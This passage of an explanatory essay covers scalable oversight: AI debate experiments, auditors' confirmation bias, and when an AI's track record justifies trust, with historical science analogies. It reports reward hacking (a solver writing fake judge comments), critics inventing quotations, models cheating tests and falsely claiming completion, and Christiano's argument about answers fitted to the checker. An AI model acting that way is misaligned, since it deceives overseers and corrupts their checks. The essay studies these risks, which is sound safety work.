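A modest benefit would not help an auditor much. If judges are right 57.6% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, their approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and would raise the engineer's confidence from 20% to 25%. Judges were right 75% of the time when they put their own confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only 28% of judgments met that threshold. Approval from one of these more confident judges would raise the engineer's confidence from 20% to 43%.

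When Carro and colleagues used AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that replaces its human judges with weak AI models therefore can't assume that debate will help those models too.

### A fairer rival for debate

The single adviser in that experiment had to defend the false statement half the time, which made it easy to beat. In practice, an AI usually gives the answer it considers best. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the adviser choose its own answer to programming problems and visual puzzles, and let a critic agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

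The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models tested. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rarely became more suspicious of right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic helps when it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and the judge checks its objections. An auditor can test for both conditions on questions with known answers before relying on a critic.

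Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This may change when the AIs are trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and well before the end of training almost all of its solutions contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic was trained alongside it, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near the peak.

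The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they made the judge even weaker, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made up for most of the weaker judge's disadvantage. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, training AIs to debate will probably teach them to manipulate the judge.

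Another response is to stop rewarding the AIs for winning. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took difficult questions on which two AI advisers disagreed and at least one was right. They asked the advisers to find the exact point in dispute and let either of them concede. Weaker AI judges were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest, so their method may correct honest mistakes but offers little protection from an AI that only pretends to cooperate.

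### Earlier debate experiments

The first clear successes came from experiments in which the judge could not see the full text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people, many of them from New York University's debating team, argued about questions on science fiction stories. The judges saw only short quotations that the debaters chose. When GPT-4 took the debaters' place, debate did no better than a single adviser.

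AI debaters soon improved. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories and software that marked each quotation matching the text. They found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied real disputes. They had 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it after questioning one or two copies of GPT-4o.

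In all of these experiments, the single adviser was assigned the wrong answer about half the time. The final accuracies were:

| Experiment | Judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | People | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 48.8% | 57.6% |

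With human judges, debate scored 9 or 10 percentage points higher each time, partly because misleading advisers did so much harm. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

Overall accuracy was highest where debaters could quote from a story. A genuine quotation is a test consequence that the judge can rely on without trusting the debater. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and found that debate beat a randomly assigned adviser on every task. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

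### Auditors who confirm what they were told

An auditor who does her own research may mostly find reasons to agree with the AI. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions about what to research. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, compared with 74% for participants without the suggestions and 73% for those with them, so the participants would have done as well by accepting every answer.

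On average, participants' research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. One participant who had been given a wrong answer wrote that nothing had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

A person can reasonably gain confidence from a search that finds nothing wrong. Suppose research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on right ones. Someone who is 75% confident in an answer and finds no problem should become 81% confident. But when the answer is wrong, 30% of searches would reduce confidence to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers would fall to 57%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they were probably treating the absence of a contradiction as stronger evidence than it was.

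Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, conversations that led to a right answer were shorter on average (4.5 participant turns, compared with 5.6), and people who asked the model nothing did best. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people who answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works as long as people know some things the model doesn't, but it doesn't protect them against a model that knows more than they do about everything.

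Showing people both sides did not clearly solve the problem. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, an older model. They were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also saw a short argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any such method had helped human judges do better than when they used a leading AI adviser that was free to choose its answer.

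### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate also assumes that an honest opponent can point to the flaw in a false argument. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described arguments where the opponent can't do this, even though both sides know the flaw exists. Suppose an AI multiplies two secret primes of 300 digits each and claims the product is prime. The opponent can run a quick test that shows the claim is false but doesn't reveal the factors. The AI divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says none of them contains a factor. The opponent has to choose a range to dispute, and the AI then divides that range into ten more. To reach a factor, the opponent would have to guess correctly hundreds of times in a row.

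A judge who did not know about the quick test would see an opponent who insists the argument is wrong but never finds an error. A scientific argument that runs to thousands of pages may have no quick test.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game, prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose a smaller claim whose estimated probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process with that claim until a human can check what remains.

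Suppose an argument consists of ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can say that the whole argument is false while giving each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true claim, for which the estimator's figure is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides its flaw among ten claims again in the next round, the estimator's figure will be off by about 1 point. Since the prover's reward depends on the size of these errors, hiding the flaw earns it very little.

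The guarantee holds only if an honest prover can answer every smaller claim it relies on and its argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts cannot greatly change the probability of the whole. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability.) If an argument depends on every one of 1,000 steps, a 0.1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion almost certain to be wrong, so the estimator can defeat even a sound argument of this kind. Mathematical proofs are often like this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check such proofs in Lean.

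Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over many questions, so a particular false claim may still win. The estimator may also need more computing power than the prover, and the amount it needs grows very quickly with the number of parts in each round.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to averages. In its example, an AI supports a claim by saying that two thirds of the published papers on the subject are correct and agree with the claim. If the AI is lying and fewer than half are correct and agree, at least a quarter of the papers it cites must be wrong or not agree. An opponent who picks one of those papers at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false statement, without knowing where the lies are. If each paper needs a similar argument to support it, and so does each part of that argument,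 the chance falls to 1 in 64, and it takes about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of exposing the lie.

But if the AI says that only 50 of 99 papers agree, a single error could reverse the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues propose rules that let the opponent win by showing that the argument is this fragile. They prove that no other rules can do substantially better without using more information about how human judgments work.

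An engineer could apply the same rule to a report about the alloy. If the case rests on eight separate kinds of test and would still stand if any two were wrong, an opponent has a good chance of exposing a false conclusion by checking a few of them. That chance is much lower if the case needs all eight to be right. The drawback is that some true claims have only a fragile argument in their favour, and she would have to reject those too.

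## From a good record on checkable claims to trust in uncheckable ones

When the engineer has run out of tests for how the alloy will behave in year 31, she can still ask how often the AI has been right about other things. People often decide this way. A patient who can't judge a diagnosis may accept it because the doctor's earlier diagnoses turned out well. Applied to an AI, the argument has three premises:

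1. The AI is right about the questions people can check.
2. The same process produces its answers to the questions they can't check.
3. That process is about as reliable on the unchecked questions as on the checked ones.

If all three are true, the AI's answers to unchecked questions are probably right too. The last premise assumes that the AI's accuracy transfers to those questions, and a longer record can't make up for doubts about that. Suppose the AI has been right 95% of the time. The engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that this accuracy transfers to her question, and that otherwise the AI's yes-or-no answer is no better than a coin toss. The answer then has a 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77% chance of being right. If the AI's record improved to 99.9%, the chance would rise only to 80%. If the record stayed the same but she became 90% sure of transfer, it would rise to just over 90%.

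### What the record measures

If the engineer picks 300 questions at random from a large pool and the AI gets them all right, she can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 1% of the pool. An AI with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. But she has to mark the answers correctly, and the pool has to include questions like the one she cares about.

A check is unreliable when wrong answers can pass it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 code changes by AI models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human work. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy, but others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix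 the problem. METR notes that the models had only one attempt and no feedback, so they may have been capable of better work. Even so, a company that counted passed tests would have overestimated how much usable code it was getting.

A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts mark more than 5,000 AI-written proofs, mostly for competition problems. On problems with a final answer, accuracy fell by 8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for OpenAI's o3 when a valid proof was also required. Someone who compared only final answers would have missed this difference and trusted o3's reasoning too much on problems with no known answer.

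Even with perfect marking, an AI can do well on easy questions and fail most hard ones. Educational testers often use this formula for a student's results:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

By the formula, an AI with an ability of 3 answers 95% of questions correctly at difficulty 0, but only 27% at difficulty 4. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to results from thousands of language models. The engineer can't apply it to her own question, because testers calculate a question's difficulty from marked answers, and nobody can mark answers to hers. Guessing the difficulty is risky, since Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little or no correlation with how hard questions were for models.

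### Different kinds of work from one system

An auditor might assume that one system has one level of reliability. Kosmos, an AI research system from the company Edison Scientific, is a counterexample. It analyses a dataset, searches the scientific literature and writes reports on what it finds, reading about 1,500 papers in a typical run. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists assess 102 statements from three of its reports. The scientists tried to reproduce each statement or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The published percentages imply these counts:

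| Kind of statement | Assessed | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 (85.5%) |
| Literature | 28 | 23 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 (57.9%) |
| All | 102 | 81 (79.4%) |

An auditor who had checked only the first two kinds would have found 84% of them accurate and might have expected the same of the interpretations. With a sample of only nineteen statements, the true accuracy of the interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%, but even the top of that range is below 84%. Interpretations are also what most readers want from a research report and the hardest part to check.

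Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos probably confused statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The assessors also noticed that it tended to overstate its claims. In one study of cooled mouse brains, it concluded that cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than increasing production of new ones. The data couldn't settle this because they recorded how much of each substance was present, but not how fast the cells were making it.

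Newer systems are also better at some kinds of work than others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gave models both tasks that a computer can mark and tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

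The research group Epoch AI found that recent AI progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these subjects, where computers can mark answers automatically and training can reward the right ones. Rapid progress on checkable questions may therefore be weak evidence of progress on uncheckable ones.

Evaluators in 2026 also found that leading models often suspect they are being tested, which weakens the premise that the same process produces checked and unchecked answers.

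### What training on checkable questions teaches

Developers can check only some of a model's answers, so they often train it on those and hope it also improves on the rest. Researchers can measure how well this works by training a model on easy questions and testing it on hard ones whose answers they know.

Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty. They trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less at distant ones, where it sometimes left a model worse than it was without training. Peter Hase and colleagues had earlier found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Kordi and colleagues suggest that such studies were too optimistic because they relied on human ratings of difficulty and only a few broad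 levels.

The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on small problems helped with larger ones in the same format under every method except plain imitation of worked answers. Kordi and colleagues trained their models by imitation, so their results may understate how well models generalize after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check. However, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on easy problems did not improve performance on hard ones, though models trained on hard problems could still solve easy ones.

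In the 2026 experiments, a change of format hindered transfer more than an increase in size did. Training had almost no benefit, or even a negative effect, when the same procedure appeared in a different format, although a special two-stage training course produced substantial transfer. An auditor should therefore be wary when an unchecked question differs in kind from the checked ones, even if it looks no harder.

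*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) reports that training an image model on easy scenes also improved its accuracy on harder ones, though the gains shrank as the scenes became more complex. The model had to produce images with exact numbers of objects in specified arrangements. Training on easy scenes raised its accuracy on the full test from 2.81% to 28.27%, compared with 46.60% after training on the full range of difficulty. On three sets of increasingly complex scenes, all harder than anything in the easy training, the gains were 17.16, 8.31 and 1.35 percentage points.

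On harder scenes, easy training achieved 79% of full training's improvement in getting individual counts right, but only 55% of its improvement in getting every count in an image right. Getting every count right is harder partly because each additional count is another chance for error. A model that gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets ten details all right only 60% of the time.

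The researchers in all these studies could mark the hard questions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure transfer directly when the final task has no reliable marking. In their example, developers want an AI that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They can train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but if those tests don't measure honesty, it could predict every result correctly and still design a useless experiment.

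### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, has suggested choosing between ways of reasoning according to their record. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post published by the research organisation Forethought, describes the proposal as follows:

1. Build several highly capable AIs that reason by different rules. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories.
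2. See which of them do best on questions that people can check, such as those in mathematics, science and forecasting.
3. Ask the best ones about questions that nobody can check, including moral ones.

Shulman described safeguards in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The rules an AI follows should be few and simple, because a large enough set could contain the answers to the test questions. One rule might be to state a hypothesis before looking at the data, and another to ask whether one would reach the same verdict if the political sides were reversed. Developers could then test whether the rules prevent deception by training an AI to deceive people while obeying them. They could also test the rules on past discoveries, for example by asking whether an AI with only the data of 1900 could have foreseen quantum mechanics.

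History offers few tests of that kind, as Shulman recognised. If developers correct an AI's predictions about quantum mechanics, they also give it a hint about nuclear weapons, so the two are no longer separate tests. With few tests, bad rules can succeed by luck. If developers try 50 worthless sets of rules on five questions, and each set has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, there is an 80% chance that at least one set gets all five right.

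Bentham's Bulldog is hopeful about the proposal but thinks it might fail, because the best rules for checkable questions may not be the best for others. Scientists may succeed mostly by finding simple theories that fit the data, whereas a correct moral view may also depend on starting with the right intuitions. The blogger still thinks this approach comes about as close as people can get, and that AIs may avoid some human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem. The blogger puts the odds at perhaps 60% that people could, at least in principle, build an AI able to settle important moral questions correctly.

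Two AIs that disagree only about whether fish farming is wrong would have identical records, so developers could not use the records to choose between them.

A commenter at Forethought objected that "Epistemology is about more than extrapolating from labeled examples". People can also ask whether an AI's basic rules of reasoning are plausible on their own, and can adjust for known differences between checkable and uncheckable questions. Bentham's Bulldog suggested adding questions whose answers people are already confident of, even though nobody can check them. The commenter thought this an improvement but said that people would still need a way to decide which answers count as right. This is a serious difficulty for the proposal, because human philosophical judgment has to select the AIs that are supposed to improve on that judgment.

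In another exchange, the blogger argued that people can know things they can't verify, since hardly anyone doubts that stars still exist after they move beyond the visible universe. A commenter replied that people know this from physics. Well-tested laws imply that the visible universe has an edge because of the speed of light and the speed at which distant stars recede, and that nothing special happens to a star when it crosses that edge.

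That is a much better reason for trust than a record alone, because it explains why moving beyond the range of observation makes no difference. The engineer may have a similar reason if she knows that the metal is under the same strain in year 31 as in year 30. Nobody has a comparable theory of why an AI that forecasts elections well should also be right about ethics.

### Each generation grades the next

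Bentham's Bulldog describes a companion plan called the escalating ladder. Philosophers grade the quality of AIs' reasoning, whether or not they agree with its conclusions. Developers use the grades to train AIs that are slightly better at philosophy than the graders, and those AIs then grade the next generation. The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, which one commenter called "not at all obvious".

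Some evidence from mathematics supports the assumption. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model on thousands of experts' verdicts, and it then correctly judged 88.1% of proofs by leading models. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 90.8%, about the same as human judges. But there would be no expert verdicts to train on for work that no human could judge.

AI graders can also be far too generous. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick gave university-level proofs an average mark of 90.2%, while human experts gave them 67.7%. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined a grader based on o3. The grader misgraded 28.9% of o3's own solutions but at most 23.3% of any other model's, and it sometimes gave too much credit to polished arguments with a fatal gap. On the ladder, each AI would grade a closely related one, so this kind of error could pass from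 one generation to the next.

If each step has a 95% chance of preserving good judgment, the chance that ten steps all do so is about 60%, and for twenty steps it is about 36%. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar chain in safety research, in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. Supporters of this approach hope that each generation can still assess a successor that is only slightly more capable. Smaller steps may reduce the risk at each stage, but they require more stages.

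Good reasoning may not lead to a single answer either. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal follower of Kant might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian. Graders could then reward steadily better arguments for both views without finding out which is right. The post suggests running several ladders and trusting the conclusions on which they converge. This would help if the ladders were independent, but AIs that learn from the same human writing may share its mistakes.

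### Answers fitted to the checker

Paul Christiano's main objection applies even to an AI with a perfect record. He described a way that training could produce such a record without producing honest answers:

1. A system has learned to predict what Alice will say. Its developers also want honest reports of what she is thinking, which take additional machinery.
2. Nobody can check the reports, so the developers reward correct answers to checkable questions and consistent, plausible answers to the rest.
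3. The system can also earn these rewards by treating every question as a different one: which answer will please the person training it most?
4. On a checkable question, that is the true answer, so the system answers exactly as an honest one would.
5. On an uncheckable question, it is whatever the checker will find most believable. This earns at least as much reward as honesty, and more when the truth looks wrong to the checker.
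6. Swapping one question for another may be simpler to learn than describing Alice's thoughts, so training may produce the system that does this.

Suppose an AI's internal model implies that the alloy will crack in year 31, for a reason that sounds absurd to engineers. An honest AI would report the crack, while an AI that fits its answers to the checker would say that the alloy will last and give a reason she finds convincing. Both would have answered every earlier question correctly, so those answers give a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between the two, however many she checks. Asking for more consistency or detail won't help her tell them apart if the second AI can supply those too.

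Christiano called the argument informal and thought it might have gaps. It applies mainly to systems that understand how people will judge their answers. But training has already produced simpler forms of this behaviour, such as the mathematics solver that wrote comments as if from its judge. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Evaluators could detect this because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures show that a model may try to pass a check when it can't do the task, but not that these models fit all their answers to the checker.

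Christiano considered several responses:

- **Train in small steps.** If weaker systems answer straightforwardly, an earlier version could help to check a later one for a sudden change from reporting what it believes to saying what earns the most reward. He feared that such methods would be fragile, but had more hope for this one, especially if researchers could understand even roughly how a system chooses its answers.
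- **Make honesty cheaper.** A system that fits its answers to the checker has to work out the truth and then decide what to say. An honest system can skip the second step, so a limit on computation might favour it. This requires a training process in which honest answers earn full marks, and developers who always chose the cheapest system could lose useful abilities.
- **Reward agreement between systems that can't communicate.** The truth might be the easiest story for them to agree on. He thought this particular scheme unlikely to work. Two systems could also agree because they share an error.
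- **Keep the system from predicting the check.** He didn't want to rely on a capable system remaining ignorant of its training. He preferred to hide random choices from it or use a checker too capable for it to simulate.

He also considered the possibility that AIs won't acquire much important knowledge that people can't access, but he doubted this would hold in the long run.

### When a record is good evidence

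A record is most useful when the AI can't tell which answers people will check, when the unchecked questions resemble the checked ones, and when it has nothing to gain from answering them differently. The engineer could arrange all of this for some of her questions. Suppose she asks the AI about flaws inside 1,000 existing girders, waits until it has answered for all of them, then cuts open 60 chosen at random. If 5% of its answers are wrong, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If she finds none, she has good evidence that few of the other 940 answers are wrong.

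Random checks can also make honesty the best strategy for an AI that optimizes only for her approval. Suppose a believable false answer earns one extra point when she doesn't check it. If she checks 6% of answers, a false answer has a lower expected score than a true one once the penalty for detection exceeds about 16 points. In Christiano's terms, the highest-scoring answer is the true one even on most questions that she never checks.

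But she can't include the alloy's condition in year 31 in a random check this year, and a capable AI may know that. She could still use the AI's record on similar forecasts, such as how 30-year-old alloys would behave in their thirty-first year, if it made them without access to the results. That record would be fairly good evidence if the old alloys fail for the same reasons as the new one, but much weaker evidence if the new alloy contains particles that no older metal had.

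An auditor can also test whether an AI's record on easy questions predicts its accuracy on harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can mark but non-experts can't. For example, a novice could use an AI's record on simple questions about metals to predict how often it will be right about harder ones, and a metallurgist could then mark the hard answers. They also suggest using research completed after the AI's training data ended. If the novice's predictions are accurate on many such questions, there is some reason to trust the same method on questions nobody can mark. This is still an extrapolation, and it fails if the AI behaves differently when no expert can check it.

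Kosmos had a partial check of this kind, as three of its seven highlighted discoveries matched findings in unpublished manuscripts or preprints that it had not consulted during its runs. In the study of cooled mice, nine of its fifteen top-ranked substances were also in the original researchers' top fifteen. Because Kosmos analysed the same data as the researchers, the match is good evidence that it could carry out the analysis, but it would not reveal a fault in the data.

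The AI's incentives may change from one question to the next even when the subject does not. Shulman gave the example of a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, its maker, and receives advice very favourable to the company. Thousands of correct answers about regulating banks or airlines would do little to remove the suspicion that this advice was biased, because OpenAI had no comparable interest in those answers.

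## How scientists came to accept things they could not observe

An auditor who accepts an AI's claim today can't know whether later evidence will prove her right. Scientists have often faced the same kind of choice, and in many cases we now know how it turned out. They correctly accepted that the Earth moves before anyone could detect the motion, and that matter consists of atoms before anyone had seen one. They also accepted that light is a wave in an invisible medium, but the medium turned out not to exist. Twice they attributed the odd motion of a known planet to an unseen one, and they were right in one of the two cases.

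### The Earth's motion

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the Earth spins once a day and circles the sun once a year. Nobody could feel either motion. In the established system of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, everything circled the Earth. In 1588 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe published a compromise, in which the other planets circle the sun and the sun circles a motionless Earth.

In 1610 Galileo watched Venus through a telescope and found that it has phases like the Moon's. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so we should only see a crescent. Galileo saw a small, almost full disc turn into a large crescent over several months. Venus can look almost full only when it is on the far side of the Sun, so it must travel round the Sun.

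Venus's phases refuted Ptolemy's system, but they fit Tycho's, in which Venus also travels round the sun while the Earth stays still. Tycho's system and Copernicus's always give the same distances and directions between the sun, the Earth and the planets. The link between Mars's cycles of 1.88 and 2.14 years, which favoured Copernicus over Ptolemy, holds in Tycho's system too. Suppose an astronomer had given Ptolemy's system a 60% chance of being true and the other two 20% each. The phases would have raised the probability of a moving Earth from 20% to 50%, and further observations of them could not have raised it higher.

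Tycho also had a good argument. If the Earth orbits the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones during the year, an effect called parallax. Tycho could measure angles to about an arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, and he found no shift. Copernicans answered that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. But bright stars look like small discs, and Tycho thought that a typical one was about an arcminute wide. A star with no measurable shift had to be so far away that the Earth's whole orbit would look no wider than an arcminute from there. If that star looked an arcminute wide from Earth, it had to be at least as wide as the orbit, which is more than 200 times as wide as the sun.

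The mistake was in an auxiliary assumption. Stars are so distant that their true discs are far too small to see, and the discs people saw came from light blurring in the eye. Copernicans were right to keep their theory, but for a long time they could not show which assumption was wrong.

The argument that persuaded most astronomers that the Earth circles the sun came from physics. By Kepler's third law, a body's orbital period is proportional to its distance times the square root of that distance, and Newton explained this by gravity. The sun is about 390 times as far away as the Moon. If the Earth's gravity kept the sun in orbit as it keeps the Moon, the sun would take 390 × √390, or about 7,700, times as long as the Moon to go round, which is nearly 600 years instead of one. Tycho's followers, who held that the sun circles the Earth, would have needed some other force to move it, whereas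 the Earth fits the pattern of the other planets if it circles the sun.

By about 1700 most astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves. The first direct sign came in 1728, when James Bradley discovered stellar aberration while looking for parallax. A telescope on a moving Earth has to tilt slightly forward to catch a star's light, just as a person walking through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella. The Earth moves at about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, which makes the tilt about 20 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Friedrich Bessel measured the first convincing parallax in 1838, at about a third of an arcsecond, which is how wide a coin looks from 15 kilometres away.

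Scientists therefore accepted that the Earth moves a generation before anyone detected aberration and well over a century before anyone detected parallax. Galileo and Kepler were convinced a century before Bradley, and not always for good reasons. Galileo's favourite proof was that the Earth's motion causes the tides, which is wrong. His readers could have confirmed that tides exist, but they would have learned nothing from this about whether the Earth moves.

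### Two unseen planets

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated using Newton's law of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the law and rejected the auxiliary assumption that no undiscovered planet was pulling on Uranus. Each worked out where such a planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune on his first night of looking, within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

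In *Second-level evidence for future-proof science?*, the philosopher Alai calculates that a random guess had a 1 in 180 chance of coming that close. He takes this to be the probability that the astronomers reached their prediction from false hypotheses, although he adds that the conclusion would be weaker if Newton's theory had been very improbable to begin with. But 1 in 180 is the probability of success by luck, which gives a likelihood ratio of at most 180. A ratio of 180 would raise someone's confidence in the hypotheses from 20% to 98%, but from 1% to only 65%.

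A false hypothesis can also succeed for reasons other than luck. Newton's law is not exactly true, but it is accurate enough near Uranus that the error didn't matter. Le Verrier's description of Neptune was further off. He put the planet about 36 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, when the real figure is 30, and estimated its mass at about twice the true value. The two errors partly cancelled, because a heavier planet further away can pull on Uranus about as strongly as a lighter, closer one. Galle's observation directly confirmed that there was a planet in the predicted direction, but it did not confirm the predicted orbit.

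In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. Its orbit slowly rotates, and the known planets could not account for about 38 arcseconds of this rotation per century (43 by modern measurements). He again proposed an unseen body or group of bodies, this time closer to the sun. A country doctor then said he had seen a dark spot cross the sun, and Le Verrier visited him and believed him. The supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Two experienced astronomers thought they saw it during the solar eclipse of 1878, but others who looked did not.

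An astronomer in 1860 had good reason to expect that the planet Vulcan existed, because Le Verrier had predicted it using the same theory and the same kind of calculation that had led to the discovery of Neptune. Vulcan would have been hard to see in the sun's glare, so each failure to find it was only weak evidence against it, and people kept looking for about half a century.

One rival explanation, suggested by the astronomer Asaph Hall in 1894, was that gravity might not fall off exactly with the square of the distance. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so 43 arcseconds per century is about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit. By Newton's formula for a planet's orbit, the exponent would have to change from −2 to −2.00000016 to produce that shift. This adjustment fitted Mercury, but the same exponent must also fit the Moon, and more precise work on the Moon's orbit soon ruled it out.

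In 1915, Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for the unexplained 43 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit without adding an unseen planet or adjusting the exponent in Newton's law. It also explained why Le Verrier's method of inferring a planet from irregularities in another planet's orbit had worked for Uranus but not for Mercury. The effect that Newton's theory leaves out gets smaller with distance from the sun, and for Uranus it is only about 0.002 arcseconds a century. In 1860 nobody could have known that the effect was much larger for Mercury, because nobody had thought of general relativity.

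### Atoms

Astronomers could settle whether an unseen planet existed by using a telescope, but no nineteenth-century instrument could show an atom. John Dalton's atomic theory of 1808 explained why elements combine in fixed proportions, but these proportions could not establish that atoms exist. As Jean Perrin later pointed out, the laws of chemistry would be the same if every atom were a billion times smaller, or even if matter were continuous. Chemists could use these laws to work out the relative weights of atoms, but not how many there were.

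The theory that gases consist of moving molecules also had problems. It predicted that the ratio between two heat capacities of a gas would be 1.67, but experimenters measured 1.4 for common gases. James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's founders, said in 1860 that this "overturns the whole hypothesis". In 1901 Perrin himself still considered the choice between continuous and discontinuous matter a question of taste, according to Chen and Hricko's *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*. Ten years later he published a paper called "The reality of molecules".

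In between, he had measured Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of any substance (2 grams of hydrogen, for example, or 32 grams of oxygen). His first method used the fact that air gets thinner with height. Gravity pulls its molecules down, and their own motion scatters them upwards. At a constant temperature, the number of molecules in a given volume would halve about every 5.8 kilometres. Perrin suspended tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, in water and assumed that they would behave like enormous molecules. The calculation then went as follows:

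1. In one experiment, for every 100 grains near the bottom, he counted 47 grains 30 micrometres higher, 23 after another 30 micrometres and 12 after another 30.
2. The number of grains therefore halved about every 30 micrometres, a distance some 200 million times shorter than in air.
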